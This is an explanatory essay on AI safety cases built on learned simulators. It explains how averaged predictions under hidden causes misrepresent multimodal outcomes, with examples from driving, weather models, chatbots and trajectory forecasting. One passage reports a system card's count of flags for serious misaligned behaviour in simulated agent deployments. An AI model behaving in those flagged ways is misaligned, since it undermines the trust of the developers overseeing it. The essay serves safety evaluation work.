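# Mean predictions that describe no real outcome in safety cases built on learned simulators

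## Safety cases and learned simulators

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways for decades, and developers of advanced AI systems have begun to do the same. Some of the evidence now comes from learned simulators, which are models trained on data, rather than built from known rules, to simulate how people, markets, AI agents or physical surroundings respond to the system being tested. Developers can use a learned simulator to test a system many thousands of times before deploying it.

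Safety cases often report simulator results as averages. When which of several distinct outcomes occurs depends on something the model cannot observe, the average may fall between them and describe something that never happens. A system can then look safe on average while it harms a whole group of people or fails everywhere at once.

### Claim, argument and evidence

The British nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of how AI developers have adopted the method. Safety cases have since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks.

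*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three parts of a common safety case layout. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence is an artefact, such as test data or simulation results, that establishes facts people can trust. The argument is the reasoning that explains why the evidence supports the claim.

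Suppose a company wants to run driverless cars in one city and claims that, in daylight and dry weather, they hit pedestrians at crossings no more often than human drivers do. As evidence, it runs 100,000 simulated crossings and counts the collisions. To apply the simulated collision rate to real streets, the company must also argue that simulated pedestrians step out, hesitate and turn back about as often as real ones in that city. If the simulated pedestrians wait at the kerb more readily than real ones do, the claim can be false even if the collisions were counted correctly.

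AI safety cases tend to neglect the argument that connects evidence to a claim. Feakins and colleagues point to a published framework on cyberattacks that places evidence directly under a claim, with no argument between them. They also object to safety cases that start only when a model is ready for release. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test aircraft didn't crash. A simulated trial that shows no harm has the same limitation, since it is one test near the end of a long process.

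Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found related gaps. Claims that a system is "no worse than" some baseline often don't say whether anyone had established that the baseline was safe, and many safety cases don't state how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence is. Lee and colleagues classify risk estimates from simulations as model-based evidence. For this kind of evidence, they look for transparent assumptions, calibration against real data and an analysis of how much the result changes when the parameters change. Calibration is the hard requirement to meet when the simulator has itself learned from data.

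### How a learned simulator differs from a physical one

A learned simulator is trained to reproduce the patterns in recorded drives, conversations or trades, whereas a physics-based simulator uses rules that engineers write down, such as those for a tyre's grip or the path of a sensor's beam. In use, the learned simulator takes in a starting situation and the first action of the system under test, and outputs what happens next. The system responds, its response goes back into the simulator, and the loop continues until the episode ends.

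A rollout is one simulated course of events from start to finish. Many learned simulators draw each step partly at random, so the same starting situation can lead to different rollouts, and a set of rollouts can represent several possible futures. A simulator without this randomness produces the same rollout every time it starts from the same situation.

Researchers call a learned simulator of physical surroundings a world model. In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li describes a world model as a system that builds an internal representation of an environment and uses it to predict the consequences of an action. Li adds that current benchmarks mostly measure visual quality, which is a poor measure of whether the predicted consequences are right.

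In classical safety testing, engineers trust the simulator and doubt the driving software. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, describe a "trust inversion" in which the learned simulator is itself an unverified product, so a test that uses one has two components in doubt. Engineers can compare a physical tyre model with a real tyre and report the error, but they have no recording to compare with a generated future. Oefinger and colleagues conclude that the gap between such a simulator and reality cannot be measured.

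That conclusion needs narrowing, because their own proposal depends on measuring the gap. They set out five levels of evidence for a learned simulator:

- Its output looks coherent and stable.
- Its rollouts change when the tested system acts differently.
- Its developer declares the conditions and the length of rollout for which it is valid, and the simulator detects and refuses anything outside them.
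- Investigators can tell its failures apart from those of the tested system.
- Within the declared conditions, simulated results correlate with real ones.

A simulated verdict counts as assurance evidence only at the last level. Nobody can check a single invented rollout against the event it depicts, because that event never happened. But a large set of rollouts can be compared with a large set of real outcomes, so "immeasurable" overstates the obstacle.

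Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two driving models, Vista and Epona. The model with better visual quality was worse at following the actions it was given. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that realistic images do not guarantee realistic responses.

### Driving worlds

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, announced the Waymo World Model in February 2026 (Waymo, 2026). It is built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and generates camera images and lidar data (distances measured with lasers). Engineers control it with driving actions, written instructions, or a layout of roads, signals and other road users. They can start from a recorded drive and simulate what would have happened had the car driven more confidently instead of yielding, or generate scenes that include a tornado or an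 elephant. A more efficient variant produces longer simulations, which Waymo needs for slow encounters such as two vehicles negotiating a narrow lane.

Waymo presents all this as a way to prepare and test its driving software. According to an earlier post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), changes to the software go through the simulator first, and Waymo must then use its safety framework to confirm the absence of unreasonable risk before release. Neither post cites a simulated result as evidence in a safety case. Waymo also concedes in the earlier post that no amount of simulation can replicate the range of situations its cars meet when they drive autonomously.

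Waymo derived its driving software, its simulator and the "Critic", a model that grades the driving, from one foundation model, which bears on the simulator's value as evidence. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of such systems, raised the general worry in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026): "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Ground truth means a record of what really happened, which people can use to check a prediction. Amy Zegart, one of the researchers whom Stanford HAI interviewed, gives an example of what can go wrong without it. In a simulated city, rain makes the roads less slippery than it would in reality. A car trained there learns to drive too fast on wet roads but passes its safety test, because the test takes place in the same simulated city.

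The companies' replies to such criticism vary in relevance. Waymo pointed to its record of ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles. That is good evidence about the cars, but it does not show how faithfully the simulator reproduces traffic. Waabi, another developer of self-driving vehicles, told Axios that its simulator had reached a "realism score" of 99.7% in paired tests, which compare how a vehicle drives in simulation and in the real world. This comes closer to answering Koopman because the real drive supplies the ground truth. But agreement in matched situations does not show that the simulator generates those situations in the right proportions, which a claim about average risk depends on.

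Waabi writes on its website that a simulator without demonstrated realism can still serve for basic software tests but is useless for building an informed safety case. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems. The regulation follows a safety-case approach and provides for validated virtual testing, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must likewise show that their virtual tools meet strict credibility criteria, UN News (2026) reports. Simulated driving therefore has a formal route into safety cases.

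### Simulated users, markets and agents

Some published safety evidence already comes from conversations with language models that play users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies in long conversations with realistic but deliberately adversarial simulated users. The share is 99.9% in conversations about mental health, 96.3% for emotional reliance and 91.3% for self-harm. These figures measure whether the chatbot's replies comply, not what happens to the user. They are also averages over messages, so the 8.7% of replies that fail on self-harm could be spread over many conversations or concentrated in a few, which would have very different consequences for the people involved.

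Academic groups have built similar tests for research, not as part of any developer's case for release. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) rates whether each reply makes further harm more or less likely. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), the researchers instruct the simulated user to move through set levels of distress over 16 turns. Because the instructions determine the distress, the test can examine how a chatbot treats a distressed person but cannot show whether the chatbot caused the distress.

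During development, a firm can test its trading program in a simulated market, where models replace the other traders, and see how prices react before it risks any money. To use the results as safety evidence, the firm would have to argue that the simulated traders react as real ones would, including on days when many of them sell at the same time.

Developers already use simulation as safety evidence for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains that the company has added simulated deployments to its safety review before release. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the new model drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence about how often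 the new model misbehaves compared with its predecessor, but a total number of flags cannot show whether many copies of a model would misbehave at the same moment.

### Distributions and hidden causes

The distribution of an uncertain quantity consists of the values it can take and the probability of each. The mean is the average of those values, weighted by their probabilities. A mode is a peak in the distribution, around which outcomes cluster. Statisticians call a distribution with several modes multimodal, which is unrelated to the word's use for AI systems that combine text, images and sound.

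When a traffic light turns amber, some approaching drivers stop at the line and others carry on at about 50 kilometres an hour. Speeds at the line therefore cluster near zero and near 50, and the mean is between the two, at a speed that hardly any car is doing.

Whether a driver stops at the junction or drives on may depend on whether they are late for work. A simulator trained on video of the junction does not have this information, so lateness is a hidden cause, meaning that it affects the outcome but the model does not observe it. Lateness is hidden only from the model, since drivers know when they are late, and better data might reveal it. Even without this information, the simulator represents the junction correctly if the car stops in some rollouts and drives on in others, in the right proportions.

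Hidden causes also differ in how many drivers they affect. Lateness affects one driver at a time, but a faulty signal affects every driver at the junction and can make otherwise scattered failures happen at the same time.

### A chatbot and its users' distress

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to release a chatbot for people who seek emotional support and claims that it does not worsen users' distress. A questionnaire measures distress on a 100-point scale before and after a period of use. Higher scores mean more distress, so a positive change means that a user has got worse.

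The developer trains a simulator on earlier users' conversations and scores. The simulator's inputs are what people type and their starting scores, with no data on their lives outside the conversation. Each rollout simulates one user over the whole period and produces a change in score. The average change across all rollouts is zero, which the developer cites as evidence for the claim.

The claim is true if every user ends the period as distressed as before. But the average change in distress is also zero when some users improve and others deteriorate by the same total amount, and then the claim is false for everyone who deteriorated.

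## How hidden causes produce an average that never occurs

Suppose that half the drivers at the amber light stop and half cross the line at 50 kilometres an hour, and that a simulator cannot tell them apart, so it must predict the same speed for every car. Its developers train it to minimise the average of the squared difference between the predicted and real speeds. A prediction of 0 is right for half the cars and wrong by 50 for the rest, so its average squared error is 1,250. A prediction of 50 scores the same. A prediction of 25 is wrong by 25 for every car and scores 625. Training therefore pushes the model towards 25 kilometres an hour, although every car either stops or crosses at 50.

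### Why squared error leads to the mean

The same result holds for any outcome with a finite spread. Let x stand for everything the model observes, Y for the outcome and a for the prediction. The conditional mean, m(x), is the average outcome among all cases that look the same to the model. The error then has two parts:

Y − a = (Y − m(x)) + (m(x) − a)

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus twice their product. Across all cases with the same x, the product averages out to zero, because outcomes lie above and below their own mean by the same total amount. That leaves:

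average of (Y − a)² = Var(Y | x) + (m(x) − a)²

Var(Y | x) is the variance, the average squared distance of the outcomes from m(x). The prediction a affects only the last term, which is zero when a equals m(x) and positive otherwise, so the conditional mean minimizes the expected squared error.

Real models only approximate the conditional mean, because data and training time are limited. More data of the same kind bring a model closer to that mean, but not to an outcome that occurs. *Reconstruction of sequential data with density models* (Carreira-Perpiñán, 2011) suggests that distributions are usually summarized by their mean, even when they have several modes, because the mean minimizes squared error and is easy to calculate.

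The error can also grow during a rollout, because the simulator uses each prediction as input for the next. Once it has put a car on the line at 25 kilometres an hour, it must predict what follows from a situation that hardly appears in its training data.

### Spread between groups and within them

Call the hidden cause, such as a driver's lateness, H. Among cases that look the same to the model, each value of H picks out a group with its own share of the cases (π₁, π₂ and so on), its own mean (m₁, m₂) and its own variance (s₁², s₂²). The distribution of outcomes is a mixture, which adds up the groups' distributions in proportion to their shares:

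p(y | x) = π₁p₁(y) + π₂p₂(y) + …

Its mean is m = π₁m₁ + π₂m₂ + …, and the law of total variance divides its spread into two parts:

Var(Y | x) = [π₁s₁² + π₂s₂² + …] + [π₁(m₁ − m)² + π₂(m₂ − m)² + …]

The first bracket is the spread within groups, and the second is the spread between them. A model given H as an input would predict each group's mean, and the spread between groups would disappear from its errors. In the amber-light case, all of the 625 is spread between groups.

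A large variance does not show that a distribution has more than one peak. If two groups of equal size have normally distributed outcomes with the same standard deviation (the square root of the variance), their mixture has two peaks exactly when their means are more than twice that standard deviation apart. A normal curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its mean and upwards further out. Halfway between the two means, the slopes of the curves cancel, so if that point is more than one standard deviation from each mean, both curves bend upwards there and their sum has a dip.

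When a hidden cause separates two groups of outcomes only slightly, the mean still describes them reasonably well. If the groups' means are three standard deviations apart, outcomes at the midpoint are about 64% as common as outcomes at the peaks. At six standard deviations, they are about 2% as common.

### A zero average for the chatbot

The developer of the emotional-support chatbot reported an average change in distress of zero. Suppose the hidden cause is whether a user has other people to talk to. For the 90% who do, distress falls by 3 points on average. The other 10% come to rely on the chatbot, and their distress rises by 27 points on average. Each group has a standard deviation of 0.5.

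The mean is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 27 = 0. The variance within groups is 0.25 and the variance between them is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 729 = 81, so the hidden cause accounts for more than 99% of the total variance. A user from the larger group ends within one point of zero only if their change is at least four standard deviations above the group's mean, which happens for about 3 users in 100,000.

| | Change within 1 point of zero | Worse by more than 20 points |
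|---|---|---|
| Mean applied to every user | 100% | 0% |
| Normal curve with the same mean and variance | 9% | 1.3% |
| Actual users | 0.003% | 10% |

The normal curve shows a common attempted fix, which is to add random variation of the right size to the simulator's average prediction. The rollouts then differ, but they still understate serious deterioration by a factor of more than seven. They also include users who improve by more than 20 points, and no such users exist.

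A model trained on absolute error instead of squared error learns to predict the median, which here is an improvement of about 2.9 points. This prediction is realistic, since many users do improve by that much, but it leaves out the 10% who deteriorate. Their deterioration is an omitted outcome, meaning a real outcome to which the simulator gives no probability or far too little.

The zero can also arise after the simulation has finished, if the simulator generates both groups in the right proportions but the developer averages the rollouts and publishes a single number. The developer can still find the two groups in those rollouts, which would not be possible if the model itself had learned only the mean.

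### When the average does occur

The mean does not necessarily become an impossible outcome when the groups are far apart, although *FlowTime* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a claim of this kind. *FlowTime* predicts how long people watch short videos, and describes "aggressive" viewers who either skip a video immediately or watch it to the end. It claims that as the modes move apart relative to their spread, the probability density at the conditional mean falls to zero, however many modes there are.

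The proof covers only two equally likely modes. If Δ is the distance between them and σ is the standard deviation around each, the density at the midpoint is

(1 / (σ√(2π))) × exp(−Δ² / (8σ²))

and this does shrink to nothing as Δ/σ grows. The result extends to two modes with unequal but fixed shares, because the mean still moves away from both.

The claim can fail when there are three modes. Suppose a third of viewers leave at the start of a video, a third leave halfway through and a third stay to the end. The mean is halfway, and a third of viewers leave at about that point no matter how sharply the groups differ. The claim therefore also requires the distance from the mean to the nearest mode to grow relative to the spread. Even when the mean matches a real outcome, it can be a poor summary, since two-thirds of these viewers do something else.

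### Safe averages of dangerous outcomes, and the reverse

A company tests a drone in a simulated tunnel. The tunnel's fans blow left on some days and right on others, but the simulator has no data on the fans. In real flights, the drone hits the left wall on half the days and the right wall on the other half. The mean of these paths runs down the middle of the tunnel and touches neither wall.

Averaging can also make safe behaviour look dangerous. When a branch falls in the middle of a lane, some drivers pass it on the left and others on the right. The mean of their paths goes through the branch. A simulator that predicts this path shows collisions that real drivers avoid, and engineers may reject a sound system or spend months correcting a fault it doesn't have.

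A version of the same problem occurs in robotics, where geometry can make the average wrong rather than just unlikely. An arm with two joints can often reach an object with its elbow bent either way. Averaging the two sets of joint angles straightens the elbow, and the hand reaches past the object. Carreira-Perpiñán, who tests a method on a simulated robot arm, notes that the mean can lie outside the set of possible values, even when a distribution has only one mode.

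### Where the mean is enough, and where it fails

The mean is enough to calculate average harm if harm is proportional to the outcome. Suppose every minute of delay costs a bus company £2. If half its buses run on time and half are 20 minutes late, the average cost is £20 a journey, the same as if every bus were 10 minutes late. The company can budget from the mean even though no bus is ever 10 minutes late. In general, the average of bY is b times the average of Y for any constant b, whatever the distribution of Y. A hidden cause that delays every bus on the same day doesn't change this long-run average, although it concentrates the costs on those days.

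The chatbot's developer could argue in the same way that total distress among users has not risen. That argument assumes that a point of distress matters equally anywhere on the scale and that one person's improvement makes up for another's deterioration. Many people would reject the second assumption. If only deterioration counts, the average harm is 2.7 points per user, and almost all of it falls on the 10% who have nobody to talk to.

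Harm is not proportional to the outcome when it depends on crossing a threshold. Suppose a user needs emergency care after an increase of more than 20 points. Ten percent of users then need it, but a calculation from the mean gives zero. The developer needs the probability of crossing the threshold, which the mean does not determine.

Irreversible losses are worse, because later gains cannot make up for them. Consider a trading program that gains 10% in 95% of months and loses everything in the other 5%. Its mean monthly return is 0.95 × 10% − 0.05 × 100% = 4.5%. If many firms run the program independently for five years, their average holding grows to about 14 times its starting value, but about 95% of the firms have nothing left. The survivors each hold about 300 times what they started with, which accounts for the whole average. A firm cannot tell from the mean return whether it is likely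 to survive the five years.

### The "average" airman

A door's height is also a threshold, and Daniels (1952) used it in *The "Average Man"?* to warn designers against averages. If a door is only as high as the average man, about half of all men have to stoop. A door high enough for a man of 6 feet 1 inch lets 95% of Air Force flyers through upright.

Daniels, a lieutenant at the US Air Force's Aero Medical Laboratory, then asked how many men were average in several respects at once. He took the records of 4,063 flyers from a 1950 survey and chose ten measurements that mattered for clothing. He counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if he fell within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, a band that held roughly the middle 30% of men. Then he eliminated men one measurement at a time:

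- Height left 1,055 men.
- Chest circumference left 302.
- Sleeve length left 143.
- Crotch height left 73.
- Torso circumference left 28.
- Hip circumference left 12.
- Neck circumference left 6.
- Waist circumference left 3.
- Thigh circumference left 2.
- Crotch length left none.

Even the nearly average men were unusual in other measurements. Daniels checked 100 measurements of one of the last two men, and only 62 fell within the middle 40% of the population. He expected measurements for cockpits or seats to give much the same result.

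The arithmetic makes the result less surprising. If the first five measurements had been unrelated, about 6 men would have fallen within all five bands. The actual number was 28, because men who are average in one respect are more likely to be average in another. But that tendency was far too weak for any man to fall within all ten.

The study found no all-average man because ten narrow conditions together exclude nearly everybody. The result doesn't require a hidden cause that divides men into two groups. If body measurements follow normal curves, their joint distribution still peaks where every measurement is average, so no other set of equally narrow bands would be expected to hold more men. A simulator that predicts many quantities at once faces the same problem. Each predicted value can be typical of its own distribution while the whole combination matches no real case.

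### Smoothed storms

The best-measured case of averaging in a learned model is AI weather forecasting. The hidden causes are differences in today's atmosphere that are too small for instruments to record but determine where next week's storms will be. If a storm may hit either of two towns, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error has moderate wind in both.

Meteorologists call the mechanism the double penalty. A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place is penalized once where the storm occurred and again where the forecast put it. In *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) calculate how strongly this favors forecasts that vary less than the weather. If forecasts and real weather have a correlation of 0.6, squared error is lowest when the forecasts' standard deviation is 60% of the weather's. With the weather's variance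 set to 1, these forecasts have an average squared error of 0.64, compared with 0.8 for forecasts that vary as much as the weather.

Researchers tested whether the error measure used in training causes this smoothing in GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model. They trained the finished model further with a new error measure that scores the strength of weather patterns separately from their position. In five-day forecasts, the original model lost a quarter of the natural variation at wavelengths of about 1,250 kilometres, and more at finer scales. The retrained model stayed realistic down to about 160 kilometres. The two figures use different criteria, because the retrained model's limit is where it starts to produce too much variation, not too little. Both versions placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 kilometres of its true position five days ahead, but the original made the storm unrealistically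 weak. Because the model's design stayed the same, the experiment is strong evidence that the original error measure caused the smoothing.

The pattern extends beyond GraphCast. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten AI weather models and used the law of total variance to prove that a forecast of the conditional mean must lack exactly the variation that nobody could predict. The seven models it classes as trained on squared error lost fine detail as forecasts grew longer. More than half the energy was missing at wavelengths of about 500 kilometres by day 5, and at about 1,300 kilometres by day 15. The other three, trained with different error measures, kept their detail, though one added spurious variation. The ten models also differ in design, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the cause than the GraphCast experiment.

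Smoothness can have sources other than training. In *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found that the European weather centre's AI forecasts were visibly smoother than its physics-based ones. They attribute part of the difference to the AI model's coarser grid and possibly part to its network design. Statistical corrections restored a similar level of detail, including the effects of hills and valleys. A correction can add these effects reliably because the terrain stays in one place, but it cannot determine where an unpredictable storm should go.

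Smoothing matters most for extremes. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted how often models forecast record-breaking weather over land in 2022, one to ten days ahead. The table shows how many records each model forecast per record that occurred. HRES is the European centre's physics-based model, and the other three are AI models.

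| Model | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 1.52 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| GraphCast | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Aurora | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The AI models forecast too few records of every type. HRES forecast close to the right number of cold and wind records but too many heat records, and 65% of the heat records it forecast did not occur. For Aurora, the model least prone to false alarms, that share was 29%. A model that rarely forecasts records is more often right when it does, but people get no warning of the records it misses.

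Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the AI models' muted extremes result from predicting the conditional mean, not from a defect. Averaging mutes extremes whatever kind of model produces the forecasts. When weather broke heat records, for example, the single HRES forecast was hotter than the average of the same centre's 50 physics-based forecasts in more than 80% of cases. But anyone who reads a conditional mean as weather that could happen will still underestimate the danger.

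Results for record heat count against another possible explanation, that AI models cannot predict anything more extreme than their training data. Wessel and colleagues tested two AI models that output many possible forecasts instead of one average. Three days ahead, record heat occurred 0.94 to 0.97 times as often as these models predicted, so they slightly overestimated its frequency. It occurred 1.48 times as often as the physics-based set of forecasts predicted. For heat, then, Garg and colleagues' claim that all data-driven models underestimate record-breaking extremes is too strong. *Beyond the record* (2026) also disputes that AI generally fails beyond past extremes, and traces the earlier concern to studies of single forecasts. The results of Wessel and colleagues cover one variable in one year and leave open whether AI models can forecast unprecedented cyclones or rainfall.

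Running an averaging model many times only partly solves the problem. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) ran three single-forecast AI models 50 times each from slightly altered starting conditions. The resulting sets of forecasts came closer to those of systems designed to produce many outcomes, but did not match them. Altering the starting conditions makes the runs differ, but each run still comes from a model that learned to smooth. A safety test can therefore contain thousands of different rollouts and still have too few extreme ones.

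## Forecasting methods that keep outcomes separate

A car approaches a junction where the road splits into a left and a right branch, with a wall between them. Sixty percent of drivers go left and 40% go right, depending on their destination, which is not in the model's input. Three seconds later, the cars are about 20 metres to the left or right of the line they approached on, with a standard deviation of 1 metre around each value. The conditional mean is 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × 20 = −4 metres, so a car on the average path drives almost straight ahead into the wall.

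A forecaster has to output more than one number to keep the two branches separate. It can output a distribution, a list of possible paths, or a different path each time it runs.

### Mixture density networks

An early solution came from Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*. An ordinary neural network outputs a prediction, whereas Bishop's outputs the settings of a mixture:

p(y | x) = α₁(x)φ₁(y | x) + … + αₘ(x)φₘ(y | x)

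Each φ is a normal curve with its own centre and spread, and each α is that curve's weight. The input x might be a map and the car's recent positions. The network uses a softmax function to make the weights positive and sum to one. An outcome with c coordinates and m curves requires (c + 2) × m outputs instead of c. The junction has one coordinate and two curves, so the network needs six outputs, which give weights of 0.6 and 0.4, centres at −20 and 20, and two spreads of 1.

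Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood, averaged over the recorded cases:

loss = −ln[α₁(x)φ₁(y | x) + … + αₘ(x)φₘ(y | x)]

The loss is low when the mixture gives the observed outcome a high density, whichever curve supplies it. A car that goes left therefore has almost no effect on the position of the right-hand curve. At the junction, the correct mixture has an average loss of 2.09. A single normal curve with the correct mean and variance has an average loss of 4.40, because it puts much of its probability on the wall. Bishop shows that the loss reduces to squared error when there is only one curve and its spread is constant.

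With enough curves and a large enough network, the method can approximate any distribution, but training often produces a much worse fit. Makansi, Ilg and colleagues (2019) report in *Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks* that training becomes numerically unstable when the outcome has many dimensions, and that the curves often end up on a single mode, which is called mode collapse. At the junction, mode collapse would omit one branch from the forecast.

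### Fixed anchor paths

MultiPath, a forecaster from Waymo, avoids this collapse by fixing a set of typical paths before training. In *MultiPath* (2019), Chai, Sapp and colleagues sort recorded paths into clusters and use the centre of each cluster as an "anchor". The network takes in an overhead picture of the road, the traffic lights and everyone's recent positions. For each road user, it outputs a probability for each anchor. For each moment along the anchor, it also outputs an offset that fits the path to the road at hand, and a spread around the predicted position.

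If k is the anchor closest to the path that the driver took, the loss is

loss = −ln(probability of k) − Σₜ ln(density of the real position at time t around anchor k plus its offset)

The first term raises the probability of the matching anchor. The second corrects only that anchor's offsets and spreads, so training on a left turn does not move the right-hand path towards the wall.

Chai and colleagues first tried MultiPath on an artificial three-way junction, where 30% of paths went left, 50% straight on and 20% right. MultiPath recovered these shares, while a model with a single output predicted the mean of all the paths. A good result was expected, because they had generated the data from MultiPath's own assumptions. On real drives from several North American cities, MultiPath's most likely path was on average 1.17 metres from the real one, no better than the single-output model. But the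 closest of its five most likely paths was on average 0.58 metres away, a benefit that a test scoring only the top prediction would have missed entirely.

A forecast is likely to omit a manoeuvre unlike any of its anchors, such as a U-turn when the anchors only go left and right. Rare manoeuvres are the most likely to be omitted, because clustering favours common ones. On some datasets, Chai and colleagues found many nearly identical clusters around a few common paths, so they spaced the anchors evenly instead.

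### Correcting only the best guess

Winner-takes-all training has the model output several guesses, without fixed anchors, and corrects only the one closest to what happened. When a car goes left, for example, training moves the nearest guess towards that path and leaves the others where they are. If it corrected every guess equally, they would all drift towards the mean.

*Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method works much like k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Each guess settles at the mean of the outcomes for which it is the closest guess, so the method still averages, but over smaller groups of outcomes. If one guess is the closest for both left-turning and right-turning cars, it settles at −4 metres, in the wall, and the other guesses never move because they are never the closest. Chai and colleagues trained such a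 model with five guesses on their three-way junction, and only one or two guesses remained active.

One earlier remedy pulled every losing guess slightly towards each outcome, but this left a false cluster in the middle. Makansi and colleagues proposed a repair in two stages:

- The first stage begins by correcting all the guesses, then only the closest few, and finally only the winner. Each reduction frees some guesses to move to a different outcome.
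- In the second stage, another network assigns the guesses to the curves of a mixture and calculates each curve's weight, centre and spread. Both networks then train together on the likelihood loss.

The methods were tested on a simulated crossing with a car and a pedestrian, where the true distribution was known. The main measure was how far probability would have to move to turn the predicted distribution into the true one, which matters more for a simulator than the accuracy of its best single guess. This distance was 3.94 for the guesses from plain winner-takes-all training and 1.89 for those from the gradual version. The complete two-stage method reached 1.57, against 1.83 for a mixture density network. Plain training did produce a more accurate best guess, with an error of 6.96 against 9.84 for the gradual version.

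Winner-takes-all training is still common. *SimpliHuMoN* (2026) uses it to predict human movement, and Wu and colleagues list several driving forecasters that also use it, including Wayformer and MTR. These two output 64 guesses, each with a probability, which other software then reduces to about five or six.

With so many guesses, several often cover the same real outcome and split its probability. Suppose six guesses cover the left branch of the junction, with a probability of 10% each, and one covers the right branch, with 40%. Software that picks the most probable guess will send the car right, although most drivers go left.

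Wu and colleagues tested two remedies that leave the original guesses unchanged. One merges neighbouring guesses into a weighted average. The other retrains only the probabilities, so that credit for an outcome is split among all the guesses near it. On nuScenes, a public driving dataset, they reduced Wayformer's output to five paths and measured how far the closest one ended from the real position. Keeping the five most probable guesses gave an error of 8.3 metres, which fell to 5.7 with retrained probabilities and to 3.1 with merging.

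On Waymo's dataset, merging reduced the error from 11.0 to 5.0 metres, but the share of cases in which all five paths missed by more than a set distance rose from 70% to 76%. Merging also averages the guesses it groups, so grouping guesses from two branches can produce a path between them.

### Predicting the peaks

Modal regression predicts the modes directly. Chen, Genovese and colleagues (2016), in *Nonparametric Modal Regression*, define its output as the set of all peaks in the distribution of outcomes for a given x:

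M(x) = {y : ∂p(y | x)/∂y = 0 and ∂²p(y | x)/∂y² < 0}

At the junction, this set contains −20 and 20. To find the set, the method places a small bump of probability on every recorded case and adds them up. It then starts from each recorded outcome and climbs to a nearby peak by repeatedly replacing y with a weighted average of the outcomes around it. Cases with similar x and y get the most weight.

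The list of peaks has no probabilities, so it is the same whether 40% of drivers go right or 1% do. A group without its own peak does not appear in the list. Chen and colleagues give an example in which one of two peaks flattens and vanishes as x changes. The result also depends on the width of the bumps, since wide bumps can merge neighbouring groups.

The method also needs a great deal of data when there are many inputs. Chen and colleagues' error rates imply that halving the error takes about 16 times as many cases when there is one input and 256 times as many when there are nine, and a traffic simulator has far more inputs than that.

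### Generators that sample whole futures

Most recent traffic simulators generate one complete future at a time. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, divide the leading ones into autoregressive and diffusion models.

An autoregressive traffic model works like a language model. Its developers cut recorded movements into short pieces and cluster them into a fixed vocabulary of motion tokens. The model uses the map and every road user's recent movements to predict a probability for each next token, and training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token in the recording. To simulate traffic, the model samples a token for each road user from these probabilities, moves them all and repeats. At the junction, "bear left" and "bear right" are separate tokens, and a car that has started to turn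 left will usually continue.

Pei and colleagues give their simulator, SMART-R1, three further rounds of training to limit the errors that build up during a rollout. In the first round, the model runs its own simulations and learns to stay close to the recordings. The second round rewards it for scoring high on a measure of realism. Training for a score can pull the model away from the recorded distribution, so the third round repeats the first.

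A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to recorded futures. It can then turn pure noise into a new future step by step. Diffusion models can represent the movements of all road users together, but Pei and colleagues describe them as slow and less reliable over long simulations.

Flow models are closely related. *Discrete MeanFlow* (2026) explains the standard form, which mixes a recorded outcome x with a random noise value ε:

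z = (1 − t)x + tε

As t rises from 0 to 1, z moves from the outcome to the noise with velocity ε − x. Many pairs of x and ε give the same z at the same t, and the network learns the average of their velocities. To generate an outcome, it starts from noise at t = 1 and follows the average velocity back to t = 0.

A flow model also learns an average, but it does not have to predict that the car hits the wall. At t = 1, z carries no information about the branch, and the average velocity points towards −4. Once z has moved a little to the left, more of the pairs that pass through it come from left-turning cars, so the average velocity points further left. The starting noise therefore determines the branch. If the noise follows a standard normal curve, values below about 0.25 lead left and higher values lead right, which gives the correct 60% and 40%.

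But the network's output changes continuously with the noise, so it cannot jump from one branch to the other at 0.25. Noise values close to 0.25 produce paths that end in the wall. Suppose the wall fills the space from −18 to 18 metres and the output can change by at most 1,000 metres per unit of noise. Then at least 1.4% of the generated cars hit the wall, although no real car does.

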